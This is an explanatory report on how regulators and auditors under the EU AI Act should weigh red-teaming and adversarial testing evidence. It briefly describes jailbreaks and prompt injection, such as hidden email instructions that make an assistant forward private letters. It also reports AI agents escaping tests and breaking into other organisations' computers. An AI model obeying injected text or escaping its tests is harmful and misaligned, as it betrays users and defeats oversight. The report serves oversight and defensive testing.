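# Adequate Adversarial Testing Evidence for AI Regulators and Auditors

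## What adversarial testing evidence is and who asks for it

Adversarial testing means deliberately attacking an AI model or system to find out how it fails. The best-known form is red-teaming. The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, when it modelled how the Soviet Union would behave, and computer security later adopted it (Feffer, Sinha et al., *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). AI developers now red-team their own models before releasing them, and outsiders ask to see the results. The EU AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends it in a voluntary framework.

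Suppose a provider reports that its model resisted several thousand attacks, all written by people outside the company. What this shows depends on exactly what the attackers targeted, how they worked, who decided that an attack had failed, and what the reader of the report has to decide.

### Attacks, targets and scores

NIST (2025) defines red-teaming broadly, as a structured effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, including unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. Feffer and colleagues compared six public exercises on early chatbots such as GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and found no consensus on scope, structure or how to assess the results. They concluded that offering red-teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater". An outsider therefore learns very little from the bare statement that a company red-teamed its model.

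Two common kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around restrictions on what the model may produce. For example, someone who is refused help with a weapon might get it by recasting the request as a scene in a novel. Prompt injection works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so text from an untrusted source can act as a command. In direct prompt injection, the user types something that overrides the system prompt, which contains the application designer's standing instructions. A customer might get a shop's assistant to offer a discount that its rules forbid. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text where the model will read it. An assistant that sorts someone's email might open a message with a hidden instruction and forward private letters to a stranger. A test made up entirely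 of jailbreaks gives little information about indirect prompt injection.

Adversarial test results depend on the target as much as the attack. A model is the trained network, while a system is the product around it, including its system prompt, filters, tools and documents. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts against the same model with and without protective filters. Without filters, 86% of the prompts succeeded, compared with 4.4% when the model was protected by the filters described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Both figures are correct, but a reader who mistakes one for the other will be badly misled. The rest of the system can also add weaknesses. For example, connecting a model to an inbox exposes it to attacks that are not possible against the model alone. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises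 many current exercises for focusing too narrowly on the model and neglecting the production system around it.

Those percentages are attack success rates, the share of attacks that produced the forbidden result. A judge decides what counts as success, and it can be a person, a program that searches for certain phrases, or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge from the standard it stands in for, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks company policy. A judge can fail to apply that standard correctly. In a public demonstration of its filters, Anthropic found that its automated grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question. Rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. That error is small for most purposes, but large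 if the finding is a single success among hundreds of thousands of attempts.

### Where the attacks come from

A provider can get attacks from its own staff, hired experts, automated search or a crowd. In-house testers know the system best and can look inside it. But they work for the company that wants to release it, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, think third parties are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". Hired experts bring knowledge of fields such as national security or medicine. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, experts had fewer limits on time and computing power than crowds, and sometimes received versions of the model without safety guardrails.

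Automated search can work without human attackers. In one common setup that NIST describes, an attacker model writes prompts, the target responds, and a judge scores the responses. Those scores then train the attacker. This method finds only the kinds of failure that the judge can recognize. Feffer and colleagues noted that the classifiers used in early automated exercises were built from existing datasets, so they covered only certain kinds of offensive responses.

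Contests, games and bounty programmes bring in large and varied groups of testers. In older exercises, testers with little time concentrated on risks where attacks succeeded easily, so harder risks may have gone entirely untested. Organisers of newer contests set the targets themselves. The competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) yielded attacks on 41 specified behaviours. For some pairs of model and behaviour, however, no successful attack was recorded, which can mean that the model is robust or that participants neglected that target.

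Providers often combine these sources. Anthropic tested its filters using bounty participants, synthetic prompts, two security firms and a British government institute. The mix affects the results because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a red team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all significantly change what the team finds.

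A crowdsourced attack corpus is a stored collection of attacks by many outside contributors, usually from a live contest. Testing with a corpus differs from a contest because the attacks are fixed, whereas contestants read the target's reply, change their attack and try again. Running the stored attacks unchanged against a model they were not written for is called replay.

Competition organisers also select among the attacks they receive. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a challenge whose organisers passed the submissions through a stricter automated judge, then took up to five attacks for each combination of model and behaviour. They ran the resulting 4,700 attacks on 19 models, two of which, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the contest. The organisers of the 2026 competition sampled up to nine successful attacks per combination, 2,679 in all, and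 did not publish most of the texts.

Such a corpus contains attacks that succeeded, mostly against other models. It leaves out the failed attempts, so nobody can work out from the corpus alone how hard the original targets were to break. The provider in the example above may be telling the truth about its several thousand outside attacks even if no outsider ever attacked its model.

### Four claims a test can support

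Adversarial testing can serve as evidence for four quite different claims. In rising order of difficulty:

1. A flaw exists.
2. The model fails at a certain rate on these attacks.
3. The system resists a named kind of attacker.
4. The remaining risk is acceptable.

One successful attack is enough to prove that a flaw exists, provided that testers can reproduce it and the judge was right. According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the harmful output by 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure raises a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the odds increase by a factor of 100. If the failure would be rare anyway, a clean result barely changes those odds. Stored attacks can work well for proving that a flaw exists. Most of the agents in the 2025 exercise violated policy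 on nearly all the tested behaviours within roughly 10 to 100 attack queries per behaviour.

Chouldechova and colleagues call a failure rate on a given set of attacks a descriptive statement. If one attack method succeeds 65% of the time and another 40%, the first did better on those prompts, under that configuration and according to that judge. A failure rate can also support a modest generalisation to other prompts drawn in the same way. Kaur calculates that zero failures in 520 independent prompts put the failure rate for such prompts below 0.57%, with 95% confidence. Any claim about other attacks needs further argument.

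The claim about a named attacker needs that argument, which starts from a threat model. Chouldechova and colleagues say a threat model specifies what counts as success, which goals attackers pursue, and the conditions they work under, including their resources and information. A rough example is an amateur with a public account and a week to spare who wants usable chemical-weapon instructions. The testers must be at least as capable as that person and as free to change tactics. NIST warns that new defences often appear very powerful but soon prove not to be robust against unforeseen types of attack.

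Anthropic's tests of its filters show the limits of a clean result as evidence of robustness. In a two-month bounty programme, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one. In February 2025 the company opened an updated version to the public for a week, this time with eight questions, and 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with it. For the first five days nobody got through all eight questions. Over the next two days four people did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

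The demonstration does not refute the bounty result, because the updated version refused fewer harmless requests than the prototype and the automated grader gave participants faster feedback than a real criminal would get. Comparing results within the week is more informative, since Anthropic left the filters unchanged throughout. The same system had a perfect record on day five and had been broken by day seven.

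No number of failed attacks proves on its own that the remaining risk is acceptable. This is partly because a model can resist every attack in a test and still fail on a kind of input that the test almost never samples but real attackers use all the time. Kaur shows that, without some assumption linking test inputs to real ones, a test in which every attack fails places no upper limit on harm in use.

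Even with perfect coverage, test results alone can't settle whether a risk is acceptable. That depends on how bad the harm would be and how much of it somebody is prepared to tolerate, and a count of failed attacks measures neither. A regulator might think releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and start from even odds that the model is unsafe. Under Kaur's decision rule, the evidence would have to cut those odds a hundredfold to justify release. A regulator who starts from the same odds but puts the ratio at ten would need only a tenfold cut, so the two could properly reach opposite decisions from the same test report.

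Finding no failures is evidence of safety if an unsafe model would fail often, and Kaur calculates cases in which it outweighs a single observed failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the absence of identified risks does not mean the risks are low. That warning applies most to rare, catastrophic failures, because one would expect testing to find none whether or not the model is safe.

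### Regulators, auditors and their tests of evidence

A regulator has the legal power to demand evidence and penalise a provider that fails in its duties. Under the EU AI Act, for example, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models. An auditor examines evidence and gives an opinion on whether a company or system meets stated criteria. That opinion may go to the company, the public, a regulator or a court.

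Researchers use the word "audit" differently. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, reserve it for checks on a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and call the wider examination of how people built and run the system "assurance". Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" for both. They want independent third parties with deep access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and to evaluate developers' systems and practices against standards. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best of current practice and relies more than the others on what the company tells the auditor. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

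Auditors and regulators can therefore want different things from the same report. An auditor might correctly certify that a provider ran its test as described and met the agreed criteria. A regulator might still decide that the risk is too high, because the criteria covered the failure rate on a fixed set of attacks and the regulator has to rule on the fourth claim.

Financial auditors have long-standing rules for deciding when evidence is good enough. These rules do not bind AI testers, but they fit the problem well. *AS 1105*, a standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), requires evidence to be sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence, and auditors need more when the risk is greater. Evidence is appropriate in quality if it is relevant to the conclusion and reliable. IAASA's *ISA 500* (2023), the Irish version of the international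 standard, defines appropriateness in the same way. The international standard-setter, IAASB (2026), proposed in August to strengthen the requirements for evaluating relevance and reliability, with comments due by 15 December 2026.

According to the PCAOB, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. If several thousand attacks all predate the model's current defences, another thousand like them add little. Relevance depends partly on timing and on whether the procedure tests the claim directly, so results for last year's version, or for the bare model when the claim concerns the product, are not relevant enough. Evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source independent of the company, and more reliable still when the auditor obtains it directly, for example by running the attacks instead of reading the provider's summary.

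Two further rules in the PCAOB standard are relevant to a crowdsourced corpus of attacks. When auditors pick out specific items to test, such as suspicious or error-prone ones, they may not project the results to the whole population. A collection of past winning attacks is such a selection, so its failure rate does not apply to attacks in general. The second rule covers electronic information that a company receives from outside and gives to its auditor. The auditor should learn where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, and should test either whether the company altered it or the controls that would prevent alteration. An auditor of the provider's report would therefore ask who wrote the attacks, how the provider received them, and which ones it left out before counting.

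## Finding which duties in the EU AI Act apply

Under the EU AI Act, whether a company must adversarially test its AI depends on what it supplies. The Act sets basic duties for general-purpose models, extra duties for the most capable of them, and separate duties for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring. Only the extra duties expressly include adversarial testing.

### Sorting models and systems

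The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of that article of the Act, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently do many different tasks, whatever product it ends up in. The definition excludes models that are still in research, development or prototyping and not yet on the market. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

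A general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. A provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model exceeds that threshold, or after learning that it will. The Commission takes notifications through a secure platform called EU SEND. A provider can argue that its model is an exception to the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model as systemic-risk even if it used less compute.

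Companies that fine-tune someone else's model usually do not become its provider. Under the guidelines, they generally become the provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Providers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, none of which requires adversarial testing. A chart in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows that free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

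An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be used in one of the sensitive fields that the Act lists, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring or law enforcement. Or it may be part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a toy, that needs an independent safety check before sale. A system in a listed field can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task, but this exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people.

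Most other systems have no testing duty under the Act, although a chatbot's provider must still make sure users know they are dealing with AI.

One product can involve several of these categories. Suppose a software firm uses a large OpenAI model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. OpenAI is responsible for the model under Article 55, and the software firm is responsible for the tool under Articles 9 and 15. OpenAI's red-team report is useful to the firm but doesn't fulfil the firm's own duty, because the firm has added instructions and filters and feeds the model documents that strangers wrote.

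| What the company provides | Testing duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | Adversarial testing (Article 55) | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Other general-purpose model | None to attack the model; documentation only | Since 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk system in a listed field | Testing, robustness and cybersecurity (Articles 9 and 15) | From 2 December 2027 |
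| High-risk system in a regulated product | The same | From 2 August 2028 |
| Other AI system | None | n/a |

According to EUbusiness, a news site on EU affairs, providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Two models from the same company can therefore have different deadlines.

### Reading Article 55(1)(a)

The duty to test takes up one clause of Article 55, and each phrase in it leaves something open.

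Providers must evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools". At a minimum, this means a written procedure that someone else could follow to get comparable results. Improvised attacks by staff would not qualify, however clever. But the Act names no protocol, and it is unclear whether a company may standardise its own. The Act's documentation rules suggest that it may, since they accept public protocols or "other evaluation methodologies".

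Testers can standardise the goals, access, time allowed and scoring while leaving attackers free to change tactics, roughly as contest organisers already do. The phrase therefore doesn't have to favour a fixed set of attacks, which every model can face in the same form.

Those protocols and tools must reflect the "state of the art", so a procedure that was good enough in 2025 may fall short in 2027 if it is left unchanged. A stored collection of attacks may also fall short as it becomes outdated. The Act leaves open who decides what counts as state of the art, and whether the relevant date is the day of the test, the day of release or the day the Commission asks.

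"Conducting and documenting" adversarial testing are separate duties. A provider that tested its model thoroughly but kept no records has broken the duty to document, and one that kept careful records of weak attacks may well have broken the duty to conduct the testing. The Act does not specify how detailed the records must be, and Article 55 leaves open whether they must include the text of each attack, the failed attempts or the judge's error rate.

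The testing must also be "of the model". Anthropic's tests with and without filters showed that a result for the whole product can be weak evidence about the model inside it. But filters are one way a provider mitigates risk, so a file with results only for the model without filters would also be incomplete. The sensible course is to report both and label them clearly.

Finally, the provider must test "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". Systemic risks are specific to the most advanced capabilities, can spread at scale, and could do serious harm across the EU, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. The Commission's examples include chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Testing only whether a chatbot can be made to swear would do little to meet this requirement, even with thousands of attempts.

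"Mitigating" implies that the provider must act on the results. If testers get past the safeguards and the provider changes nothing, it needs a good explanation. But "with a view to" describes a purpose, and the clause sets no pass mark. A provider with a 5% attack success rate could comply while another with a 1% rate fails, depending on what the attacks achieved. Whether the remaining risk is tolerable falls under the next clause, Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks more generally.

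### Who tests, when, and what goes in the file

Article 55 does not specify who should do the adversarial testing. Recital 114, in the Act's preamble, mentions "internal or independent external testing", to be used "as appropriate". Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't create duties. So the Act alone does not require every provider to use outside testers, although a provider that never does may have to explain why internal testing was appropriate. The code of practice gives its signatories much less freedom to choose who does the testing.

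The recital specifies that providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to" its first release, and should continue to assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout its life. A single round of testing before launch is therefore hard to defend for a model that stays on sale for two years and gains new tools in that time.

Providers must also keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI lists the contents, and its second section applies only to models with systemic risk. It has three items:

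- a detailed description of the evaluation strategies, with the results, the criteria, the metrics and the method for finding limitations
- where applicable, a detailed description of the measures for internal or external adversarial testing, and of adaptations such as fine-tuning
- where applicable, a detailed description of the system architecture and how the software components fit together

Article 55 requires adversarial testing for these models, so the words "where applicable" are unlikely to exempt providers from describing it.

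A bigger gap is that the item on adversarial testing covers the "measures put in place", meaning how the provider organised the work. Only the first item, on evaluation strategies, covers results. A provider could try to satisfy the adversarial testing item by describing its bounty programme and contractors, without saying whether anyone broke the model. Article 55 treats adversarial testing as part of model evaluation, so the annex is better understood as requiring the results of the attacks as well. Otherwise the Act would require a record that testing took place but no evidence about the risk.

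### High-risk systems

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process that includes testing. The provider uses the tests to choose the best risk management measures and to check that the system works consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements. The provider must test the system before it goes on sale or into use, and must measure the results against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it defined in advance.

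That last requirement is stricter than anything in Article 55. The maker of the applicant-ranking tool has to decide before testing how often the tool may fail. The maker can't see a failure rate of 3% and then set the limit at 5%.

In other respects, Article 9 is narrower than adversarial testing. It covers the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, whereas an adversarial tester also looks for misuse that nobody foresaw. A provider could meet much of Article 9 with ordinary functional tests, such as checking that equally qualified applicants get similar scores.

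The Act addresses hostile behaviour mainly in Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness here largely means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people or other systems interact with the AI. For cybersecurity, a system must resist outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, inputs designed to make the model err, and attempts to extract confidential information.

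Article 15 requires resilience but leaves the method to the provider, while Article 55 specifically requires adversarial testing. The ranking tool's maker could in principle show resilience through its design, for example by stripping hidden text from every CV before the model reads it. But it would struggle to prove that this works without having someone plant instructions in CVs and try to get a weak candidate to the top. Red-teaming is therefore good evidence under Article 15, even though the article doesn't require it by name.

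The documentation requirements are also stricter for high-risk systems. Under Annex IV, the documentation must identify the system's version and how it relates to earlier versions, and include test logs and test reports signed and dated by the people responsible. Annex XI, the corresponding list for general-purpose models, has no such requirement, even for the largest models.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The original start dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, as published by the Council of the EU. The Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. It did not change the start date of Article 55. The enforcement rules for general-purpose models already apply (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

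### Standards and the three ways to show compliance

Article 55(2) gives providers three ways to show that they comply, and they differ in legal value.

The most valuable way for a provider to show compliance is to follow a European harmonised standard, because this creates a presumption of conformity. The Commission must start by assuming that the provider complies with a duty, as far as the standard covers that duty. For example, following a standard on documenting attacks would not protect a provider whose attacks were too weak.

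For this purpose, a standard must come from a European standards body at the Commission's request, and the Commission must have published a reference to the standard in the *Official Journal*. The Commission's 2023 request to two such bodies, CEN and CENELEC, covers the requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, robustness and cybersecurity. It does not cover Article 55. At the end of 2025, the *Official Journal* listed no harmonised standards under the AI Act. Delays in writing them were one of the Commission's reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

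The international bodies ISO and IEC have moved faster, publishing ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of how to test AI systems, in 2025. They were still drafting a companion part on red-teaming that year. Such a document can help show that a protocol is "standardised", but on its own it carries no presumption of conformity under EU law. Before relying on any standard, a provider or auditor should check whether the *Official Journal* lists it.

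The second way to demonstrate compliance is the code of practice. Providers "may rely on" an approved code until a harmonised standard is published. This is weaker than a presumption. It gives a provider an accepted method of proof, but the Commission can still conclude that the provider didn't follow the code or that its evidence was poor. Signing still has practical advantages. Under the July 2025 guidelines, the Commission will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and Article 101 requires it to take code commitments into account when it sets a fine. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed.

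A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Meta chose this route in July 2025 when it announced that it would not sign the code. The only legal benefit is that the provider can choose its own methods. The guidelines suggest that such providers compare their measures with those in the code, and warn that they may get more requests for information and for access to their models. The code is therefore a natural benchmark for auditors, even when a company has rejected it.

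### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, acting through its AI Office. It describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice. If they aren't enough, it has four formal powers:

- Under Article 91 it can require documents and information.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
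- Under Article 93 it can require a provider to comply or reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
- Under Article 101 it can impose fines for intentional or negligent breaches.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Cornelißen adds that the Commission can also fine a provider for refusing access to a model, or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to an information request.

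If a provider's reply under Article 91 reports several thousand outside attacks but omits that they were all replays, the omission could be grounds for a fine, even if the model turns out to be safe. In a press release, the same omission would only be unhelpful.

The Commission's power to run its own tests also changes what a provider should keep. The Commission adopted detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* on 20 July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the rules came into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers did.

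Under this regulation, the Commission can request access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, as well as the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Access may extend to every level that the provider gives its own employees. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. Otherwise, a provider could watch the attacks and patch against them one at a time.

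Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. That deadline applies only at this stage, not to ordinary information requests. A provider that has not kept its logs is unlikely to be able to reconstruct an old red-team exercise in three weeks.

The Commission has five years from the conduct to fine a provider. Each request for information or access restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. In urgent cases involving serious harm, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. These measures require a prima facie finding that the provider broke the law.

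These rules cover general-purpose models, while the procedure for AI systems is still in draft. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, dated 19 November 2026, responds to a separate proposal on how the Commission would run cases involving AI systems. The systems the AI Office oversees include those that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider, such as a developer's own chatbot.

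The AI Office may not be able to use all of this at once. Its evaluation unit has a staff of 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office can also draw on outside experts, a scientific panel of 60 and a lead scientific adviser, but for most models it will still have to rely largely on what providers send it.

### The first requests for information

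The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents general-purpose AI providers, so this is close to a first-hand account. Press reports don't conflict with this date. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published two days later, places the requests in the same week. The 1 September date on Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) is the article's publication date.

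The Commission sent providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55, Mätzler reports. The exact wording isn't public, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the safety questions to Euractiv. The Commission asked how providers protect their models from theft, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

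Two of the Commission's first questions bear directly on adversarial testing, and both go beyond whether it took place. A provider can't answer the question about access by giving the number of attacks, and to answer the one about recommendations, it must show what changed after somebody found a flaw.

The August requests did not go to every provider. Virkkunen said the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. In September a spokesman would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request, according to Cornelißen. By then both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers. The spokesman, asked about an incident report from OpenAI, said such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures the company plans to take.

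Formal requests to both companies followed in October, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on the 9th. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By late November the Commission had asked for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists questions about the number of incidents, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

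The same newsletter describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They say the EU should build the capacity to check claims such as evaluation results. Their description of the current situation is fair, since all publicly known enforcement steps so far have been requests for information.

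On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. As of 6 December, the Commission had opened none. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Any such case would have to address the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which has an exclusion for research. The incidents happened during tests, and legal experts quoted in October doubted that the Act covers them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55(1)(b) partly supports this view, because it covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from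 its release and use. But it applies only to providers of general-purpose models, so the case may depend largely on whether the models involved, or earlier versions of them, were already on the EU market at the time of the escapes.

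## Applying the code of practice's standards for model evaluations

The code of practice is far more specific than Article 55 about what makes a good evaluation. Its standards are in the Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, along with a glossary of key terms.

### Signatories and the four risks they must assess

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 companies have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. That chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have such models. Some of the 21 companies have therefore probably accepted duties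 that don't yet affect them.

For each such model, a signatory must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model could enable an attack or accident, for instance by making such weapons much easier to build
- loss of control: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- cyber offence: the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities automatically
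- harmful manipulation: someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The provider must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to critical infrastructure, and write scenarios for how each risk could materialise. These scenarios later determine how strong the attackers in the tests have to be.

Weapons risk and loss of control need different tests. Jailbreak attempts are a suitable test for weapons risk, where the danger is a user seeking forbidden help. With loss of control, the adversary may be the model itself, so testers have to see what it does when it has a chance to evade oversight. Collecting more jailbreaks would reveal little about that behavior.

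### Three tiers of testing

The code sets different standards for testing depending on when a provider does it and why.

| Testing | When | Must meet Appendix 3? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-touch evaluations | At trigger points during development and afterwards | No | Automated evaluations |
| Full evaluation | Before release, and again when circumstances change | Yes | Red-teaming, benchmarks, studies with human participants |
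| Post-market monitoring | From release to retirement | No | Bug bounties, community-driven evaluations, user feedback |

Lighter-touch evaluations are quick checks at trigger points that the provider has chosen and justified in its safety framework. A trigger could be a date, an amount of training compute or the moment when more users get access. The code expressly exempts these checks from Appendix 3, which contains the quality standards. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) points out that the results of these checks can oblige a provider to do more extensive evaluations. However, good results never remove the need for a full evaluation before release.

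A provider must complete the full process before it places the model on the market. It must repeat the process if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because the model gained new tools or a serious incident occurred. It must also repeat the process at least every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed. The provider can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate.

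Measure 3.5 lists eleven example methods for monitoring after release, including bug bounties, community-driven evaluations, public leaderboards and watching online forums for patterns of use. The provider must take the list into account but doesn't have to use any particular method. It must also give independent outside evaluators access to the model, unless an exemption applies.

The same crowdsourced contest could therefore fall under either of two standards. If a provider runs it as monitoring, the contest can be rough and still useful, since a single new jailbreak may be reason enough to reassess the model. If the provider cites it as part of its full evaluation, the contest has to meet Appendix 3. An auditor should first find out which use the provider is claiming.

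### Choosing methods that suit the risk

Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations of a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) describes capabilities as what a model can do, propensities as what it is likely to do, and affordances as what its setting makes possible. In a test of cyber risk, the ability to write working attack code is a capability, a tendency to use that code without being asked is a propensity, and a live internet connection is an affordance.

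The provider must choose methods that are appropriate for the model and the risk. The listed examples include red-teaming, question sets, benchmarks, simulations, human uplift studies and model organisms. Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps people with a task. Model organisms are models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave so they can study the behaviour. Although the list includes red-teaming only as an example, Article 55 requires adversarial testing, and Appendix 3.3 requires providers to evaluate their safeguards under attack.

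The code requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviours, the limits of the model's capabilities and properties that nobody designed. A fixed set of attacks can't meet this requirement by itself, because testers need the freedom to follow up on surprises. If a model refuses a request but reveals part of the answer while explaining why, a good tester pursues that instead of moving on to the next prompt as a script would.

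The provider must also design its tests using outside information, such as research literature, incident databases or interviews with experts. If criminals are known to split a forbidden task across several conversations, a test that uses only single-message attacks would miss that method.

In the code, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced one, that version with few or no safeguards, and any in wide use. The provider should also consider any reasonably foreseeable software around the model. A file with results only for a heavily filtered chatbot is therefore incomplete if business customers can use the same model through a less protected interface.

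### Showing that an evaluation is rigorous

Under Appendix 3.1, an evaluation in the full process must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free from flaws in method that could undermine them. The glossary suggests these ways to show it:

- using large enough samples, and measuring statistical significance and power
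- disclosing the settings of the test environment
- controlling for confounding variables and spurious correlations
- keeping test data out of the model's training
- repeating the evaluation under varied conditions, such as stronger prompts or different safeguards
- inspecting transcripts in detail
- reducing bias in human scoring, for example by blinding the scorers or reporting how often they agree
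- making the model's reasoning more visible to evaluators
- measuring or reducing the model's ability to evade oversight
- disclosing how the provider creates and manages new evaluations

Keeping test data out of training is especially important for stored attacks. If a developer has trained its model to refuse a published set of jailbreaks, a perfect score on that set may show only that the training worked on those examples. Varying the safeguards reveals whether the model refused an attack or a filter caught it.

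External validity means that the results are a suitable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A provider can show this by documenting the test environment, including how diverse it is and how it differs from the real world. For example, if each red-teamer had one hour and a limit of 50 messages, the provider should report those limits and explain why the results still apply to people who can keep trying for weeks.

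Reproducibility means getting consistent results with the same data, code, techniques and conditions. Independent experts can review or repeat the evaluation, or the provider can securely give the AI Office enough data, code and documentation to do so. Public interfaces, technical standards and tools also help make evaluations reproducible.

These are all examples, so a provider may use other methods. Completing several items on the list does not prove that an evaluation is valid. A test can have a large sample and careful statistics and still rely on attacks that no competent criminal would use.

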